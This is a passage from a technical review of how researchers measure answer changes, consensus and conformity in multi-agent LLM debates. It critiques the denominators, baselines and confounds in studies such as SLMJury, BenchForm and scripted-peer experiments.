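Stopping debates once the models agree also makes long debates look worse than short ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that one-round debates ended with the correct answer about 82% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer ones. The extra rounds may not have caused the errors, because questions that divide a group are usually harder.

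Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, studied small models that judge whether a student's solution is correct. Three agents each see the question, the reference answer and the student's work. They give separate verdicts and then criticise one another's reasoning for up to five rounds, stopping when they all agree. If they never agree, a majority vote decides the verdict.

In one group, all three agents ran on Qwen3-4B at different temperatures, which control how random the model's output is. Incorrect peers swayed a correct agent in 35–40% of the cases where the agents initially disagreed. Across 64,824 judgements, the group scored 87.04%, slightly below the 87.81% that Qwen3-4B scored alone.

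The 35–40% figure is a share of split cases, not of initially correct answers, so it isn't a harmful flip rate. With three agents and two possible verdicts, a split can contain one or two correct agents, and Laddha and colleagues don't explain how they counted splits with two correct agents. They also don't report how often a correct agent persuaded an incorrect one. The group lost less than one point overall, so either splits were rare or corrections offset most of the losses.

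All seven of Laddha and colleagues' main debating groups scored below their strongest member. This is a demanding comparison for mixed groups. In one group, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B scored 87.8%, 76.9% and 86.0% alone, an average of 83.6%. Their debate scored 84.5%, which is better than a member picked at random would score on average but worse than Qwen3-4B alone.

### When the initial answer comes from another model

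*More Debate, Same Evidence* calculates its percentages of changed labels by comparing two different systems. A single GPT-5 mini judge gave the initial label for whether a source supported a text. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, debated for two rounds, and a fixed rule combined their verdicts into the final label. The panel repeated each example in all six speaking orders.

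Of the labels that changed, 54.3% ended correct on RAGTruth (texts generated from retrieved documents), 50.2% on Composed (items that join four claims about Wikipedia topics) and 29.6% on WiCE (single claims of the same kind). No agent revised its own answer, so the change of model, the role prompts or the debate could have caused any of these changes.

The choice of reference model also affected the results. On VitaminC, a test built from small edits to Wikipedia, the panel was 8.5 points more accurate than GPT-5 mini but, according to the paper, 1.3 points less accurate than a reasoning model. The difference on RAGTruth moved from +2.0 to −2.3 points, while the difference on WiCE hardly changed. The paper presents these as comparisons in which only the reference changed, but the VitaminC figures don't quite fit that description. The panel originally scored 85.3% and the new reference scored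 90.9%, a gap of 5.6 points rather than 1.3, so the panel's results or the sample probably changed too.

The denominator is also unclear. WiCE has 500 examples, or 3,000 trials across the six speaking orders. GPT-5 mini was wrong on 17.2% of these trials, so the panel could correct at most 516 labels. The paper reports 809 changed labels that ended correct, so the count must use some other unit, perhaps individual agents or repeated runs. The panel can also abstain, which counts as an error. Changing a wrong label to an abstention is therefore a wrong-to-wrong change, so 50% is not the exact break-even point.

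The paper's separate results for supported and unsupported texts are more informative. On RAGTruth, the panel correctly labelled 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported texts than GPT-5 mini did, but 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. A general shift towards the label "unsupported" would produce this pattern even if no agent found new evidence. Such a shift corrects some errors and creates others, and its net effect depends on which kind of error was more common at the start.

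### How the choice of comparison changes the count

The main studies differ in what they compare and in what they divide by.

| Study | Group and rounds | Comparison | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wynn and colleagues | Three agents, same or mixed models; two rounds | One round with the next | Agents' answers, pooled over rounds |
| Liu and colleagues, standard debate | Three agents; two rounds | Initial answer with final answer | All MMLU items; unit not stated |
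| Liu and colleagues, HCP-MAD | Two agents, up to four rounds; then five voters | Initial answer with final answer | All MMLU items, though only split ones can flip |
| Laddha and colleagues | Three agents; up to five rounds | Initial verdict with later verdicts | Cases that began with a split |
| *More Debate, Same Evidence* | Three agents; two rounds | Another model's label with the panel's label | Changed labels only |

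Comparing only the first and last answers misses any flip that is later reversed. In one of Liu and colleagues' transcripts, two agents worked out the age of a phone. One answered 12 years and the other 8, which was correct. Each then switched to the other's answer. Counting flips from one round to the next records one harmful flip and one beneficial flip. If the agents then swapped back, comparing their first and last answers would record no flips.

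Intermediate rounds can also show where a correct answer came from. On a physics question in the same paper, the two agents began with different wrong answers, A and C. The first agent then switched to the correct answer, B, while the second switched to the first agent's original answer. Both chose B in the following round. Comparing only the first and last answers gives two beneficial flips, but only the second agent could have copied B from its peer.

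A drawback of counting flips in every round is that a single agent that keeps changing its answer can contribute many of them. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) counts transitions between answers across five rounds and leaves out any in which the experimenters' software can't read one of the two answers. This changes both the number of flips and the number of transitions they are divided by, so reports should include the number of transitions left out.

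Counting flips only on questions that split the group shows more clearly how agents respond to disagreement, but the result no longer describes the whole benchmark. Hao and colleagues began with 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and analysed 1,040 (21%) that had divided the group. A five-point gain in accuracy on those questions would raise accuracy on the full set by only about one point if the other answers stayed the same.

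Groups that mix models need separate flip counts for each model. Suppose a strong agent starts with 90 correct answers out of 100 and a weak one with 40. The strong agent makes nine harmful flips and no beneficial ones, and the weak agent makes nine beneficial flips and no harmful ones. The pooled harmful rate is 6.9%, the pooled beneficial rate is 12.9%, and average accuracy is unchanged. These pooled figures hide the strong agent's fall from 90% to 81% and the weak agent's rise from 40% to 49%. Such differences are likely in practice, since *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) reports that stronger models change fewer answers in the first debate round.

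### Counts from newer models

Full transition counts for models released in 2026 are scarce, and most come from settings other than an ordinary debate. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) put GPT-5.6-Luna in a team with two smaller models, and the team made far more harmful flips than beneficial ones. But the experimenters chose questions on which one added sentence misled GPT-5.6-Luna, and they included equal numbers of initially correct and incorrect teams. This was a stress test, so we can't use the result to predict how often such a team would go wrong on typical questions.

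In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), models answered yes/no questions and then had a chance to revise after reading that experts disagreed.

| Model | Harmful flips among all answers | Beneficial flips among all answers | Harmful share of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 28 of 250 (11.2%) | 6 of 250 (2.4%) | 82.4% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 9 of 226 (4.0%) | 3 of 226 (1.3%) | 75.0% |
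| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 249 (1.2%) | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | 42.9% |

The last column divides harmful flips by all flips, so it doesn't measure how readily a model changes its answers. GPT-5.6-terra has a harmful share of 82.4%, but it made harmful flips on 11.2% of its answers. The column can also make an accurate model look gullible. A model that starts out right on 80% of yes/no questions, and is equally likely to flip a right or a wrong answer, will have a harmful share of 80%. Claude Opus 4.8 changed only seven answers, too few to show which direction is more common.

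*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers slightly older models that appear to have judged a debate rather than taken part in one. By counts calculated from the paper's percentages, GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of 30 wrong judgements and abandoned 2 of 168 correct ones. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 6 of 14 and abandoned none of 184, while the older GPT-4o corrected 8 of 27 and abandoned 11 of 171. The gain was statistically significant for GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini 3 Flash. These results suggest that some newer models hold on to correct answers better, though judging a debate between two sides is a different task from answering when peers disagree.

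### Disagreement from peers and difficult questions

Flip counts from ordinary debates show which way answers moved, but not why. Wynn and colleagues found that correct agents had a higher harmful flip rate when no other agent shared their answer, and they read this as a sign of social influence. The same pattern could also arise because agents tend to be isolated on hard questions, where correct answers are more often lucky.

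Suppose three identical agents answer equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Each is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 30% of the time on the hard ones. They then answer again at random with the same chances, without reading anything.

| Peers who were also correct at first | Chance that the question is hard | Chance that a correct agent flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 67% |
| One | 44% | 36% |
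| Two | 4% | 12% |

The harmful flip rate falls steeply as the number of allies rises, even though no agent has influenced another. Peer influence may well add to this effect in real debates. Measuring how much it adds requires either peers whose answers are fixed in advance or a control group that reconsiders the same questions alone.

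## How often agreement is right, by where the group started

Flip rates describe individual agents, but the user of a debating system usually gets a single answer from the group. If every agent ends on that answer, the user may take their agreement as a sign that it is correct. To judge how much to trust unanimous answers, an experimenter needs to know how often they are right and how many agents were right before the debate.

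### Consensus rate and consensus correctness rate

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, measure separately how often a group comes to agree and how often that agreement is correct. Let I be the set of questions on which the agents' initial answers differ. Let C be the questions in I on which all the agents give the same final answer, and let C* be the questions in C on which that answer is correct. With bars for the number of questions in a set, the two measures are:

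consensus rate = |C| / |I|

consensus correctness rate = |C*| / |C|

Suppose a group disagrees at first on 40 questions, then ends unanimous on 30 of them and is right on 18 of those. Its consensus rate is 75% and its consensus correctness rate is 60%. The other 12 agreements are wrong, so 30% of the initially split questions end in wrong consensus. Neither rate covers questions on which the agents agreed from the start.

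Shen and colleagues tested whether a few sentences about the agents' relationships would change these rates. In teams of three different models, each agent revised its initial answer twice. In some conditions, the system prompt gave each pair of agents a score for attitude, trust or influence. A positive influence score meant that the agents should follow each other's lead, and a negative one that they should be contrarian. The table shows results for the influence prompts on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with a team of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B. The rows for correct consensus and no consensus are calculated from the other figures.

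| | All scores negative | All scores positive |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus rate | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| Consensus correctness rate | 66.9% | 58.4% |
| Split questions ending in correct consensus | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Split questions ending in wrong consensus | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Split questions ending without consensus | 66.2% | 23.1% |

The positive prompt more than doubled the consensus rate, but a smaller share of the agreements was correct. Correct consensus rose by 22.3 points and wrong consensus by 20.8, so the additional agreements were right only about half the time. This comparison is approximate because the prompts also affected the initial answers, so the two conditions had slightly different sets of split questions.

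The relationship scores have no bearing on which answer is true, so agreement that depends on them is poor evidence that an answer is right. However, the percentage changes that Shen and colleagues report imply that the team's consensus rate was between 57% and 74% with no relationship text. More than half of the 43-point difference therefore probably comes from the contrarian prompt suppressing agreement that would otherwise have occurred.

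A group can have a lower consensus correctness rate without being less accurate, because groups that stay divided still return a majority answer. This team's final vote was more accurate with positive scores than with negative ones, for all three kinds of relationship and on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Ordinary prompts, which leave the scores out, were usually better still, with higher accuracy than fully positive prompts in 10 of 12 comparisons across the two teams that Shen and colleagues tested.

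*From Debate to Decision* reports that 469 of 1,963 initially split questions (23.9%) ended in wrong consensus by the third round. This is the same measure as the 11.2% and 32.0% in the table. Batra and colleagues instead use a "wrong-unanimity rate", the share of all questions on which the three agents end with the same wrong answer, including those on which they agreed on that answer from the start. Debate consistently raised this rate.

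### A table by the number of agents initially right

The consensus correctness rate combines groups that had nearly solved a question with groups in which nobody had the answer. An experimenter can separate them by using the answer key to count how many agents were right at first. The table below, which uses invented numbers for five agents and 200 questions, has a row for each starting count and columns for whether the final answers were a correct consensus, a wrong consensus or no consensus. Groups with no correct agent have two rows because some start unanimous and others start split.

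| Agents initially right | Questions | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, all with the same wrong answer | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0, with different wrong answers | 14 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 24 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 36 | 32 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 70 | 69 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 128 | 45 | 27 |

The agents initially disagreed on 114 questions. They reached unanimous agreement on 89 of these, a consensus rate of 78.1%, and the agreed answer was correct on 59 of the 89, a consensus correctness rate of 66.3%. Both rates exclude the 15 wrong agreements from before the debate, which make up a third of all the wrong agreements in the table.

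Of the 45 wrong agreements, 23 began with no correct agent. These reflect shared error, since no agent had a correct answer for the others to adopt or abandon. Better debating rules are unlikely to help much, but a different model or a source of new information might. A group that starts with no correct agent can still reach the right answer, as some of Du and colleagues' groups did. The agents may combine parts of several arguments, or one may get the question right on another attempt.

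In another 18 wrong agreements, one or two agents started with the correct answer, but the group failed to recognise it. A vote on the initial answers would also have failed on many of these questions, but not necessarily all. If two agents are right and the other three give three different wrong answers, the correct answer has the most votes.

Only four wrong agreements began with a correct majority. These are the clearest cases of lost knowledge, because a vote before the debate would have been right. Many such cases in a real table would suggest that correct agents give up their answers too easily, and the experimenter could check which peers or arguments they followed. If all five agents start out right, they have no dissent to respond to, so any change probably comes from their own instability.

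However, an initially correct answer may be a guess. If five agents all guess among four options, exactly one will be right about 40% of the time, and three or more about 10% of the time. Some groups that seem to lose a correct answer therefore never had a good reason for it. A matching table for agents that reconsidered alone would show how often correct answers become wrong without debate. The rows also describe whole groups, unlike Hao and colleagues' breakdown of individual agents' accuracy by the number of correct peers.

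Shen and colleagues report some of these transitions for their team of three. Of the questions that began with two agents right and one wrong, 2.8% ended in wrong consensus with negative influence scores and 1.9% with positive ones. Of those that began with two agents sharing a wrong answer, 4.4% ended in correct consensus with negative scores and 4.8% with positive ones. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. The rise in wrong consensus from 11.2% to 32.0% must therefore have come almost entirely from groups without a correct majority. They don't separate the groups with one correct agent from those with none, so the figures don't show how often a correct answer was available.

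### Majorities and minorities in a logic puzzle

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) examined how individual agents respond to right and wrong majorities. They used puzzles in which each player is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Agents must work out every player's role from the players' statements and a reliable hint, such as the number of spies. Each puzzle has a known solution, so the experimenters could score every role separately.

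The teams usually had three agents, and most mixed different models. Each agent first assigned a role to every player. The group then discussed one player at a time, and after each discussion every agent could revise its answers. Wu and colleagues recorded whether each agent was in the majority or the minority before a discussion, and whether its answer was right before and after.

For every model, agents that started in a correct majority were still right at the end more than 97% of the time. Models differed much more when their agents started in a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the correct answer in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, did so in only 3.6%.

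Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker agents may defer to the majority instead of engaging with the evidence. But the experiment did not test the same agents reconsidering alone, so differences in ability and difficulty could explain part of both this result and the 97% figure, as in the earlier example of random re-answering.

Agents in a minority were more likely to keep a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards an agent's initial answer. A more favourable explanation is that correcting a wrong answer may be harder than confirming a right one. An agent that has worked out a role correctly can recheck its deduction against the statements and find that it holds. A wrong agent has to notice its mistake and then find the right role, so it could fail even if it had no attachment to its old answer.

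These percentages are per agent per discussion, so they can't be entered directly in the table of group outcomes. If two agents form a majority with the same wrong answer, and each corrects itself in 34.4% of such cases, the majority is fully corrected between 0% and 34.4% of the time, depending on how often the two correct themselves together. The observations also aren't independent, because each puzzle contributes several discussions and errors in one can carry over into the next.

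Wu and colleagues also looked for features of the initial answers that predicted the outcome, using a regression on 745 debates that controlled for initial accuracy, puzzle size and several other factors. Debates that began without a clear majority had final accuracy, measured as the share of roles the group got right, about 8.5 percentage points higher than otherwise similar debates. Their agreement, averaged over the rounds, was about 12 points lower. Some of that gap is probably built into the measure, because it covers the whole debate and these groups started out divided. Still, someone who judged the debates by agreement would have underrated these, which tended to end more accurately.

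### Agreement in one round and agreement that lasts

So far, consensus has meant agreement in the final round. Some systems instead stop as soon as the agents agree, but that agreement may be temporary. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange reasoning, the first agent finds an error and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A system that accepts the first majority returns 17, while one that waits another round can return the correct answer, 13.

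Ruan and colleagues built a system called Aegean that uses two settings to decide when to stop. The quorum, α, is the number of agents that must give the same answer, and the stability horizon, β, is the number of consecutive rounds that agreement must last. With α = 2 and β = 2, the three agents above would need a third round, because the majority for 13 has lasted only one round.

On GSM8K, with three agents and a quorum of two, Aegean was right 85% of the time when it accepted the first agreement and about 98% of the time when it required two rounds. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy further. Waiting both rejects unstable answers and gives the agents another chance to read one another's reasoning and correct mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

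In a test with five agents on olympiad maths problems, Aegean's accuracy was about 43% whether it required three, four or all five agents to agree. Unanimity seems to have added little information beyond a majority, though this result comes from one benchmark and one set of models.

Ruan and colleagues prove that Aegean's answers never get worse over time. The proof assumes that an agent reading several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Every harmful flip in a debate contradicts this assumption.

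The paper's own test only partly supports the assumption. Llama 3.1-8B improved greatly after reading solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed after reading Llama's. But the assumption implies that Llama should then have been right on every problem DeepSeek-R1 had solved. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 started at 70% correct and Llama reached only 54.4%. The assumption therefore failed on at least 15% of the problems, even though average accuracy rose.

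Once a group is unanimous, continued agreement is also weak evidence that it is right. Each agent then reads only responses that support the shared answer, so the agreement may last even if the answer is wrong. Experimenters should record when consensus first appeared as well as whether it lasted. *From Debate to Decision* accepted an answer as soon as a group was unanimous. When that happened before the last round, the answer was right 67.9% to 94.9% of the time, depending on the subject. Engineering debates stopped after 1.8 rounds on average, and 17.4% of the accepted answers were wrong.

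### Questions without an answer key

Many questions people might give a group of agents have no agreed answer, so an experimenter can't calculate a consensus correctness rate. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures what information remains in the discussion as the agents come to agree. It uses 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit that had divided human readers and 1,044 news articles on disputed issues, each with a yes/no question.

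GPT-5 broke each background text into short factual statements and labeled a statement critical if it could affect the answer. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned position of yes or no. The agents wrote posts setting out their facts and positions, then revised the posts over three rounds. After each round, GPT-5 listed the facts each post still contained and the position it supported.

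Wan and colleagues measure fact retention with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either. For the whole group, they compare the set of all facts the agents received with the set of all facts in the agents' current posts. If the agents received 12 facts between them and their posts still contain six, retention is 50%.

They measure disagreement with stance entropy:

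H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the proportion of agents that hold a given position, and the sum is over the two positions, yes and no. With natural logarithms, five agents split three to two have an entropy of 0.67. A four-to-one split gives 0.50, and unanimity gives zero.

After three rounds, groups had lost about 22% to 73% of the critical facts, depending on the model, the type of question and which agents could read one another's posts. Stance entropy also fell, so the agents agreed more while their posts contained less of the original evidence. With GPT-4.1 on news questions, retention fell by 67.8 percentage points when all agents could read one another's posts, compared with 19.2 points when agents revised their posts alone. Rewriting can therefore explain some of the loss, but most of it depended on agents reading one another's posts.

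Agents may have left facts out of their later posts but still taken them into account. The prompt for the first post required every fact, while later prompts asked for one paragraph that kept as many as possible. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate useful summarising from harmful loss. The label "critical" is also uncertain, as human annotators agreed with it about 77% of the time.

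Retention for individual agents is harder to interpret, because the Jaccard index also falls when an agent gains new facts. An agent that keeps all five of its original facts and adds five from its peers scores 50%. The group figure avoids this problem because the agents together started with the full set of facts.

The convergence in positions also has several possible causes. Wan and colleagues assigned the initial positions, so an agent may have moved back to the view its model would normally take. They report that the final majority matched the model's direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, and conclude that consensus partly follows the model's prior tendency. However, the model had read the full background before giving that answer. A group that successfully combined its members' facts would often reach the same answer, so we can't tell from the match whether the agents returned to a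 fixed prior or used the evidence well.

Prompting agents to hold firmly to their original views kept their positions much more varied, as measured by stance entropy, but had little effect on fact retention. An experimenter who can't score the answers therefore needs to measure both stance entropy and fact retention.

Neither measure shows whether a consensus is right. To test effects on accuracy, Wan and colleagues used moral dilemmas on which almost all human readers had agreed, and kept those that a single model judged correctly when given the full background. Groups of agents with partial information judged 19.2% of these cases wrongly. Because the single model had judged every selected case correctly, the groups could not do better than it. The agents also started with incomplete facts and assigned positions, so some of the errors may have been present before the discussion removed any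 information.

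## Experiments with scripted peers

In a live debate, an experimenter can't choose what an agent reads, so the influence of its peers is hard to separate from the difficulty of the question. Many researchers therefore replace the peers with scripted messages. Only one agent is real, and the experimenter decides how many peers disagree with it, whether they are right and how they phrase their answers. The experimenter can then ask the same question once with correct peers and once with wrong ones.

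### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built a benchmark of this kind, BenchForm, in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. It contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning and language problems. Each agent answers them under five protocols. In the raw protocol, it answers alone. Under correct guidance, six named peers give the correct answer before the agent responds, and under wrong guidance, they all give the same wrong answer.

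The last two protocols add a history of five earlier questions. Under the trust protocol, the peers answered the earlier questions correctly but give a wrong answer to the current one. Under the doubt protocol, they were wrong before and are now right.

Weng and colleagues' conformity rate is the harmful flip rate when peers give wrong guidance and the beneficial flip rate when they give correct guidance. Their independence rate is the share of a model's correct solo answers that stay correct under both the trust and doubt conditions. The table shows results for six of the 12 models.

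| Model | Accuracy alone | Harmful rate, wrong peers | Beneficial rate, correct peers | Independence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-405B | 74.1% | 10.0% | 29.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 24.4% | 53.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 69.1% | 28.9% | 56.1% | 57.6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 64.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 26.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.0% | 35.3% | 32.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.9% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 20.3% |

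For 11 of the 12 models, the beneficial rate (the share of wrong answers that became correct with correct peers) was higher than the harmful rate (the share of correct answers that became wrong with wrong peers). This doesn't show that correct peers are more influential, because random re-answering would also produce a higher beneficial rate. The answers with and without peers come from separate runs, the agent never sees what it answered alone, and all 12 models were right more than half the time alone. For GPT-4o, random re-answering would make the beneficial rate about 2.6 times the harmful rate, and the observed ratio was 2.2.

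A low harmful flip rate can also be misleading, because a model that tends to reject whatever its peers say will seem to judge independently if it is tested only with wrong peers. Llama3.1-70B had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, but it tended to move away from its peers' answers whether they were right or wrong. Its accuracy fell from 64.1% alone to 45.4% with correct peers, and rose to 73.7% with wrong ones. The effect was extreme on a task that asks whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, where rejecting one answer leaves only the other. On that task, it scored 57.7% alone, 8.3% with correct peers and 96.7% with wrong peers.

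Harmful flips were most common under the doubt protocol, where the rate averaged 47.2% across the largest model from each of five series, compared with 31.3% under trust and 23.5% under wrong guidance. The peers are right in the doubt protocol, so these agents abandoned correct answers that the whole group shared, which the term "conformity rate" describes poorly. Weng and colleagues conclude that models learn to distrust peers more readily than to trust them. The prompts allow a simpler explanation, because the history includes answers attributed to the agent itself, which always match the peers' answers under trust and always differ under doubt. A model that merely continued this pattern would produce the same flips.

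Asking agents whether others influenced their answers doesn't settle the question. Weng and colleagues interviewed two models about answers that had changed between protocols. Llama3-70B's responses acknowledged the influence of others in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B's did so in only 7 of 260.

### Misleading correct agents and correcting wrong ones

Qu and colleagues compared harmful and beneficial flips in one experiment. They tested four open-weight models (seven to nine billion parameters) on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, including four BBH tasks, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Each agent answered alone, then read one-line messages from six named peers, such as "I am leaning toward (D)", and answered again with its first answer still visible. The models always chose their most probable output, so changed answers mostly reflect the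 new prompt rather than random sampling.

In the mixed condition, which served as the baseline, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In one of the other two conditions, all six peers gave the correct answer, and in the other, all six gave the same wrong answer.

| Model | Harmful flip rate, mixed → all wrong | Beneficial flip rate, mixed → all correct |
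|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Unanimously wrong peers raised the rate of harmful flips by 47.3 percentage points, while unanimously correct peers raised the rate of beneficial flips by 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. In their regression, the effect on the odds of a harmful flip was about five times the effect on the odds of a beneficial one.

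The baseline accounts for part of this difference. In the mixed condition, the correct answer leads every wrong answer by three votes to one. Moving to six wrong peers turns that two-vote lead into a deficit of six, a swing of eight votes, while moving to six correct peers extends the lead to six, a swing of four. Per vote of swing, the harmful rate rose by 5.9 points and the beneficial rate by 4.7. This adjustment is crude, since Qu and colleagues found that extra votes have diminishing effects, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the baseline.

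The baseline also limits how far a rate can rise. With mixed peers, Qwen2.5-7B already corrected 55.6% of its wrong answers, so its beneficial rate could rise by at most 44.4 points. With unanimous peers, it rose by 42.6 points, and the model adopted its peers' answer almost every time, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Comparing the final levels avoids these problems. For Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the harmful rate (the share of correct answers that wrong peers turned wrong) was higher than the beneficial rate (the share of wrong answers that correct peers corrected). For Qwen, the two rates were nearly equal, with the beneficial rate slightly higher. If the increases are compared instead, the exception is Mistral, the only model whose beneficial rate rose more than its harmful rate.

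But the levels come from different questions. As Qu and colleagues note, the questions an agent first gets wrong are probably harder, which may make it less able to recognise the right answer when peers offer it. Their follow-up figures allow a fairer comparison, restricted to initially wrong answers. Of these, 52.7% moved to the correct answer when the peers agreed on it, and 56.8% moved to a wrong answer when the peers agreed on that. The second figure is less certain. Agents that had already chosen the peers' wrong answer could not switch to it, which lowers the figure, but the figure may also include some switches to other wrong options.

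The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. Six assertions without reasons can overturn most of a small model's correct answers, and for three of the four models this happened more often than correct peers fixed a mistake. That should worry users of such a system whatever the cause. But the experiment doesn't establish that a wrong answer from peers is more persuasive than a right one when the question and the number of votes are the same.

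A better baseline would use peers who give no answer. Qu and colleagues tested this with six peers who all said they were unsure, and 25.3% of answers still changed. For Llama, 44.0% changed, compared with 39.5% with mixed peers. Qu and colleagues don't divide these changes into harmful and beneficial flips, so we can't subtract them from the rates above.

### The number, wording and labels of peers

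Counting every harmful flip as conformity can overstate the peers' influence, because the agent may switch to a wrong answer that no peer gave. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, count only flips to an answer the peers gave. They tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA (factual questions without answer options). The table shows how often an initially correct agent switched to its peers' wrong answer.

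| Peers' messages | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority with one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, answer only | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Unanimous, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Unanimous, with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When four peers gave a wrong answer without explanation on MMLU, agents that abandoned a correct answer switched to the peers' option 83.6% of the time. An agent choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick it a third of the time. This is good evidence that the agents were responding to the content of the messages, not just to a longer prompt.

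It made little difference whether peers gave a brief reason, although the reasons supported wrong options and may have been poor. Peers who sounded certain were less persuasive than peers who only stated an answer. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat professed confidence as suspicious. This is possible, but the result shows only that the wording had an effect.

Some of the answers these agents changed had been guesses. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that about 12% of correct answers on MMLU were lucky guesses, and up to 57% on GPQA, so they separately analyzed the answers that agents had kept when shown one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of those on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. This filter is imperfect because it selects answers that are hard to overturn as well as answers that weren't guesses, but guessing doesn't explain the whole effect.

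Labels that carry no evidence can also change how often agents adopt a wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer. Without labels, the agents adopted it 13.3% of the time. When the prompt assigned the agent to "Group Blue" without explaining the groups, the rate rose to 16.4% if the peers were also in Group Blue and fell to 4.2% if they were in Group Green. The lower rate isn't a sign of better judgement, because a group's colour has nothing to do with whether its answer is right.

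Qu and colleagues tested labels that might seem more relevant, such as "team leader" and "senior expert". Giving one of the mixed peers such a label raised the harmful flip rate from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the beneficial rate from 32.7% to 30.4%. With unanimous peers, a label added only two or three percentage points to each rate.

In a further test, Qu and colleagues gave labels to between one and five of the six peers. The labelled peers all supported one answer and the others all opposed it. As the number of labelled peers rose from one to five, agents switched to their answer more often, by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues attribute this increase to authority. But the number of peers supporting the answer also rose from one to five, and the shift from minority to majority alone could have produced the increase. Only a matching series without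 labels would separate the two effects.

### Prompts that ask agents to think again

Qu and colleagues tested two reasoning prompts to try to keep agents from following wrong peers too readily. A chain-of-thought prompt asked the agent to work step by step both before and after it saw its peers. A reflection prompt asked it to reconsider after it had responded to them. The researchers averaged the results over conditions with and without authority labels.

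| Prompt | Harmful flip rate, all peers wrong | Beneficial flip rate, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Chain of thought | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Both prompts reduced harmful flips, but also beneficial ones. With chain of thought, agents facing unanimously correct peers kept their original mistake 50.3% of the time, up from 27.4%. Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent's written reasoning, which stays in the conversation, commits it to its first answer. Alternatively, reasoning may have already fixed the easier mistakes in the first round, leaving those that were harder to correct.

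Reflection mostly returned agents to their first answers. Qu and colleagues compare it to a partial reset, though it was somewhat selective, reversing 47.9% of harmful flips and 29.8% of beneficial ones.

Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with a different set of prompts. The strongest published method they tested, also a form of reflection, preserved 7.9 percentage points more of the correct MMLU answers when peers were wrong, but accepted 15.3 points fewer of the corrections when peers were right. The method would still raise overall accuracy if every agent faced unanimous opposition of this kind and more than about 66% of the initial answers were correct. In real groups, wrong agents probably meet a correct consensus more often than correct agents meet a wrong one, which would raise that threshold.

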